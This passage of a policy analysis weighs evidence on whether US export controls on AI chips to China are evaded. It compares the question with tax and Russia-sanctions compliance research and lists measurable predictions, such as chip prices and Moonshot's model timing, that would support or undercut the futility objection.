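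When few people are looking for evasion, finding none is weak evidence that the rules are being followed. A member of Congress said in early 2026 that BIS had only 11 officers checking the users of exported goods abroad. Huang also told senators that Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company under investigation, had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections.

People who talk about evasion often have something to gain. Nvidia could sell more if officials thought smuggling was rare. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* contrasts the Nvidia CEO's past certainty with his many answers of "I do not recall". An enforcement agency can use evidence of smuggling to ask for a larger budget.

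*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns of this kind of bias across AI policy, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. It compares calls to delay AI regulation until there is more proof with similar calls from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and argues that early rules should aim to produce evidence. The comparison doesn't show that today's critics are wrong, but the argument for rules that produce evidence applies well to evasion. A rule that requires location checks or sales records also creates the data needed to find out whether people obey it.

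### What tax and sanctions research suggests

Tax research gives a sense of ordinary non-compliance. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans pay about 85 percent of their taxes voluntarily and on time. They misreport about 1 percent of income when an employer reports it and withholds the tax, but 55 percent when hardly anybody else reports it to the government.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues found the same pattern in a Danish experiment with random audits. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers and banks reported, but substantial for income that people reported themselves. Most taxpayers seem to comply largely because they can't easily hide their income.

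The 15 percent of tax that goes unpaid is roughly comparable to the 21 percent in the table above for the case where China would have had a fifth of the world's capacity. Both figures give the amount evaded as a share of what the rule should have captured, although unpaid tax also includes honest mistakes. Income tax still raises most of what is owed despite this gap.

Trade restrictions can be evaded far more. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), from the Kyiv School of Economics, found that in the first ten months of 2023 Russia's imports of the foreign goods most useful to its army were only about 10 percent lower in value than before the sanctions. The quantity fell further if Russian buyers had to pay more for each item, but the result is still close to what we would expect if the rules were simply evaded.

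AI chips should be easier to control than the parts in that study, many of which are small, cheap and made by a lot of companies. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. Weight and price also make smuggling AI systems harder, although Huang was wrong to argue, as he used to, that diversion was implausible because a large system weighs nearly two tons.

The tax findings also suggest that evasion will differ between AI rules. A duty that depends on what a company reports about itself, like New York City's hiring law, resembles income that nobody else reports. The smuggling rate for chips is a poor guide to evasion of that kind of duty, or of a safety test that an outside auditor carries out at one of a handful of large AI companies.

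### Results that would count for or against the objection

The remote-access rule offers an unusually good test of the futility claim because it closed a route that some developers relied on much more than others. The following results would be informative:

| Measure | Result that supports futility | Result that counts against it | Other possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of restricted chips in China | Falls close to the world price while the ban remains | Stays well above it | Changes in Beijing's import limits |
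| Rented capacity abroad after February 2027 | Chinese companies return through intermediaries | They don't return | Licences or cheaper domestic chips |
| Moonshot's next major model | Arrives around January 2027 | Arrives in mid-2027 or later | Safeguards against distillation |
| Gap between the best models | Stays near seven months or narrows | Widens through 2027 | American spending |

Moonshot released its last three major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If that pace holds, the next is due in January 2027, but a source told Reuters to expect it around the middle of the year. Even if it comes on time, researchers would need to find out where Moonshot trained it, since training under a licence or with computing capacity acquired before the rule would not be evasion.

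Comparing developers helps separate the causes. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. If the rule works, Moonshot should slow down more than DeepSeek. Alibaba is a poorer test because it probably has a large stockpile. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that safeguards against distillation should first affect smaller updates to existing models, while limits on computing power should mainly affect large new models. If a flagship model is late but updates arrive on time, that would therefore suggest the rule caused the delay.

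Some people have made predictions that others can check. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, expects the US-China AI gap to widen throughout 2027, until Huawei and other Chinese companies can supply enough chips, according to VietnamPlus' *Khoảng cách công nghệ AI Mỹ-Trung Quốc có thể nới rộng*. In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027. Z.AI's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long".

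Evidence for perversity will take longer to appear. A wider gap in 2027 would be consistent with both Castro's argument and his opponents', because he expects the benefit to China to come later. Huawei's growing market share doesn't settle the question either, since it rises whenever Nvidia sells less. The evidence would support Castro if China ended up with more total computing capacity, or better models, than it would have had with free access to American chips. To make his claim testable, he would have to say by what year he expects this to happen.
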